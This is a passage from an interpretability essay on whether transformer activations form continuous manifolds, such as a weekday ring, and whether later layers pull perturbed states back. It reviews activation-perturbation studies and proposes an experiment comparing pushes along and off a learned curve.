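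A transformer's inputs are also discrete. An animal turning from north to east faces every heading in between, and its compass usually passes through the corresponding states. A sentence can jump from Monday to Thursday, and each new token starts from its own input vector rather than the previous token's state. Because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday, the days can't be used to test whether the ring is continuous there. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 would produce a long-lived loop in persistent homology, lasting from scale 0.87 to 1.95. This would show that the days are arranged in a ring, but not that the model uses the states between them. Variables that can take intermediate values, such as the mean of a list of numbers, are better suited to testing continuity.

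### Do later layers undo a push?

Ordinary transformers may still correct their states within a single pass. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where they affect it a lot. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

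Fernando and Guitchounts moved Llama's states to a grid of points in the plane of the first two principal components. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards their usual path. States moved at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it, though layer 31 is the last layer, so states moved there had almost no chance to recover. The test used a single prompt, and the changes were not small, because replacing a state with a point in the plane discarded its other 4,094 dimensions.

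In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Over later layers, the component along the added vector shrank, and the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed activations rose back towards 1. Neither result shows that the whole disturbance shrank. It could have rotated into other directions, and cosine similarity rises without any correction if the residual stream grows while the disturbance stays the same length.

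The push also left traces elsewhere. When the researchers perturbed one of ten sentences at an early layer, the model could identify the sentence with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. Attention heads in the next layer had already responded to the perturbed sentence, so its effect could reach later tokens before it faded at its source. (*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) speculates that models track how far such states lie from the usual manifold.)

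In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a different explanation for damping. In theory, a network that computes with superposed features has to suppress the interference between them while still responding to the features. They rotated activations at an early layer towards candidate feature directions, such as one for gender, and towards mixtures of two such directions. They then measured how far each rotation had to go to have a set effect near the end of the network.

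They summarised the results with an exponent, which is 2 if mixtures are as effective as pure directions and higher if they are less so. It averaged 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts and 2.03 for random ones, and the contrasting-prompt result held up in six models. The difference is small, since at 2.42 an even mixture of two equally effective directions has to go only about 6% further than either alone to have the same effect. The researchers mention that a return to a low-dimensional manifold might also cause damping, but they did not test this.

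Finlayson and colleagues moved states around circles through real activations and measured how quickly the output of several layers changed. The output changed slowly near a real activation and faster further away. Between two unrelated real activations there was usually a barrier, where small movements had large effects. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance mostly lacked these barriers. The researchers call the regions of slow change attracting basins, but their measure is relative. It shows that the layers stretch distances less inside a basin than outside it, not that they shrink distances there.

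The basins help to predict behaviour. When the researchers steered English text towards Chinese, they chose the strength separately for each state so that it landed in the Chinese basin. On a new kind of text, this produced non-Chinese outputs 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. But barriers between states suggest separate stable regions rather than a continuous attractor, along which a state can move freely. The researchers tested random pairs of states, so we can't infer whether barriers also separate neighbours on a curve, such as the states for counts of 42 and 43. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations may lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

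### A test for restoring dynamics

None of these damping studies compared equal pushes along and off a known curve. An experiment that did so could determine whether a transformer pulls states back to its manifolds:

1. Choose a finely graded variable, such as a character count, and estimate its curve separately at every layer, using prompts set aside for this purpose.
2. At one early layer, push a state along the curve to another value. In separate runs, push it equally far off the curve, once within the subspace that contains the curve and once in a random direction outside it.
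3. At every later layer, measure the state's distance from that layer's curve and its position along it, and compare both with the unperturbed run.

On a circle of radius 10, rotating a state by 30 degrees moves it a straight-line distance of 5.2. The matching push within the plane moves the state the same distance towards the empty centre. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) similarly used pushes of equal size to compare changes in a vector's angle with changes in its length.

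The curve needs a new fit at each layer because it may turn or change shape. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used Procrustes similarity to compare the shapes formed by the average states for eight variables at different layers. Growth of the residual stream matters less because it affects all the pushes and largely cancels in their ratio.

| Explanation | Push along the curve | Push off it, within its subspace | Push outside the subspace |
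|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers ignore the push | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Later layers damp every push | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Later layers remove interference from outside the subspace | Persists | Persists | Shrinks |
| Later layers restore states to the curve | Persists | Shrinks | Shrinks |

The middle push is the most informative because it distinguishes a protected curve from a protected subspace. As a further check, researchers could combine two pushes by moving a count from 42 to 50 and then pushing it off the curve. Restoring dynamics should bring it back to 50. In an equivalent test in the mouse hypothalamus, activity returned to its new place on the line.

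If the count instead returns to 42, the model may be rereading the original value from earlier tokens, much as a landmark corrects a compass. Repeating the test with attention to earlier tokens switched off after the push would show whether it is. Finlayson and colleagues found similar patterns of growth around real activations in some experiments with nearly all the context removed, which suggests that some of the structure they found comes from the feedforward steps.

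### A higher standard of evidence

This experiment would be very hard in an animal. Researchers studying the hypothalamus could stimulate five neurons at a time and could not return the brain to exactly the same state before each attempt. With a transformer, researchers can restore the same state thousands of times and push it in any direction by any amount. They can also calculate how any stack of layers would stretch or shrink a tiny push, because they have all the weights.

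Claims about transformers should therefore meet a higher standard. A ring that matches an animal's heading may be the best evidence available from a mouse, since nobody can rewrite its head-direction cells one by one. In a language model, a ring that matches the weekday should only start an investigation, because researchers can erase it, move states along it and compare the effects with those of the same changes in random subspaces. This standard applies fully only to models with public weights. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can look for the same curves in open models.
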